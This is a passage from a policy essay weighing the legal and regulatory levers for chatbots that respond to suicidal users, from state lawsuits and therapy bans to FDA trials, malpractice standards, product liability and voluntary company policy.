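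Several ratings could change quickly. The eight states suing OpenAI want court orders that would make it modify ChatGPT and strengthen protections for users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order could be far more precise than a jury's award of damages. Adding a single condition to Medicare's payment rules would make those rules more precise by just as much, though they would still reach very few people.

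### What critics of each lever miss

Critics point out that the therapy bans take away help when clinicians are scarce. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, told the Associated Press that offering a chatbot to people with suicidal thoughts because of that shortage was "such a privileged position". A cheap substitute can reduce the pressure on governments and insurers to pay for real care, and it may become permanent while a state waits for proof of harm. This is a reasonable argument for restricting what companies can sell as treatment, though it would be stronger if Illinois had also funded more clinicians.

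Even if crisis-protocol laws only required chatbots to display a phone number, they would considerably improve the worst products, since companion chatbots rarely referred simulated teenagers to a specific resource. A minimum standard most helps users of companies that would otherwise do nothing, and those companies rarely publish policies or get sued.

Device law is slow partly because it requires companies to produce evidence before the public is exposed to the risk. No other rule in the table routinely requires this. The lack of trials on suicidal users is a problem for every rule discussed here, and the FDA could require such trials for products that claim to treat depression. The results would also help companies whose products the FDA doesn't regulate.

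Malpractice law may never apply to ChatGPT directly, but it contains the most detailed account of what a competent response to a crisis involves. A family suing over a defective design could use that account to argue that the chatbot should have asked whether the user had a suicide plan, helped them draw up a safety plan and checked on them later. A court could accept that account as evidence of how the chatbot should have been designed without deciding that a chatbot is a therapist.

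No court has yet found a chatbot maker liable for a suicide, which is a fair reason to doubt product liability. But the lawsuits have already made public information that no statute required companies to disclose, and they may produce the internal records needed to determine what caused the changes of 2025. Liability also covers failures that legislators didn't foresee, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. None of the first companion laws dealt with this problem, but a jury can consider it once someone has been hurt.

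Insurance payments reach few chatbot users, so their best use may be to fund research. Medicare or a large insurer could pay for a randomised trial comparing two chatbot responses to a crisis among consenting patients, with clinicians available at night. If one response led more people to get help, developers could also adopt it in products that no insurer pays for.

Every other measure has to work through a company's voluntary policy. A court can award damages and a legislature can require a protocol, but someone at the company still has to decide how the model should answer a person who has already tried the hotline, and train it to do so. Voluntary policy is still the easiest measure to dismiss, since the company can abandon it whenever it likes.
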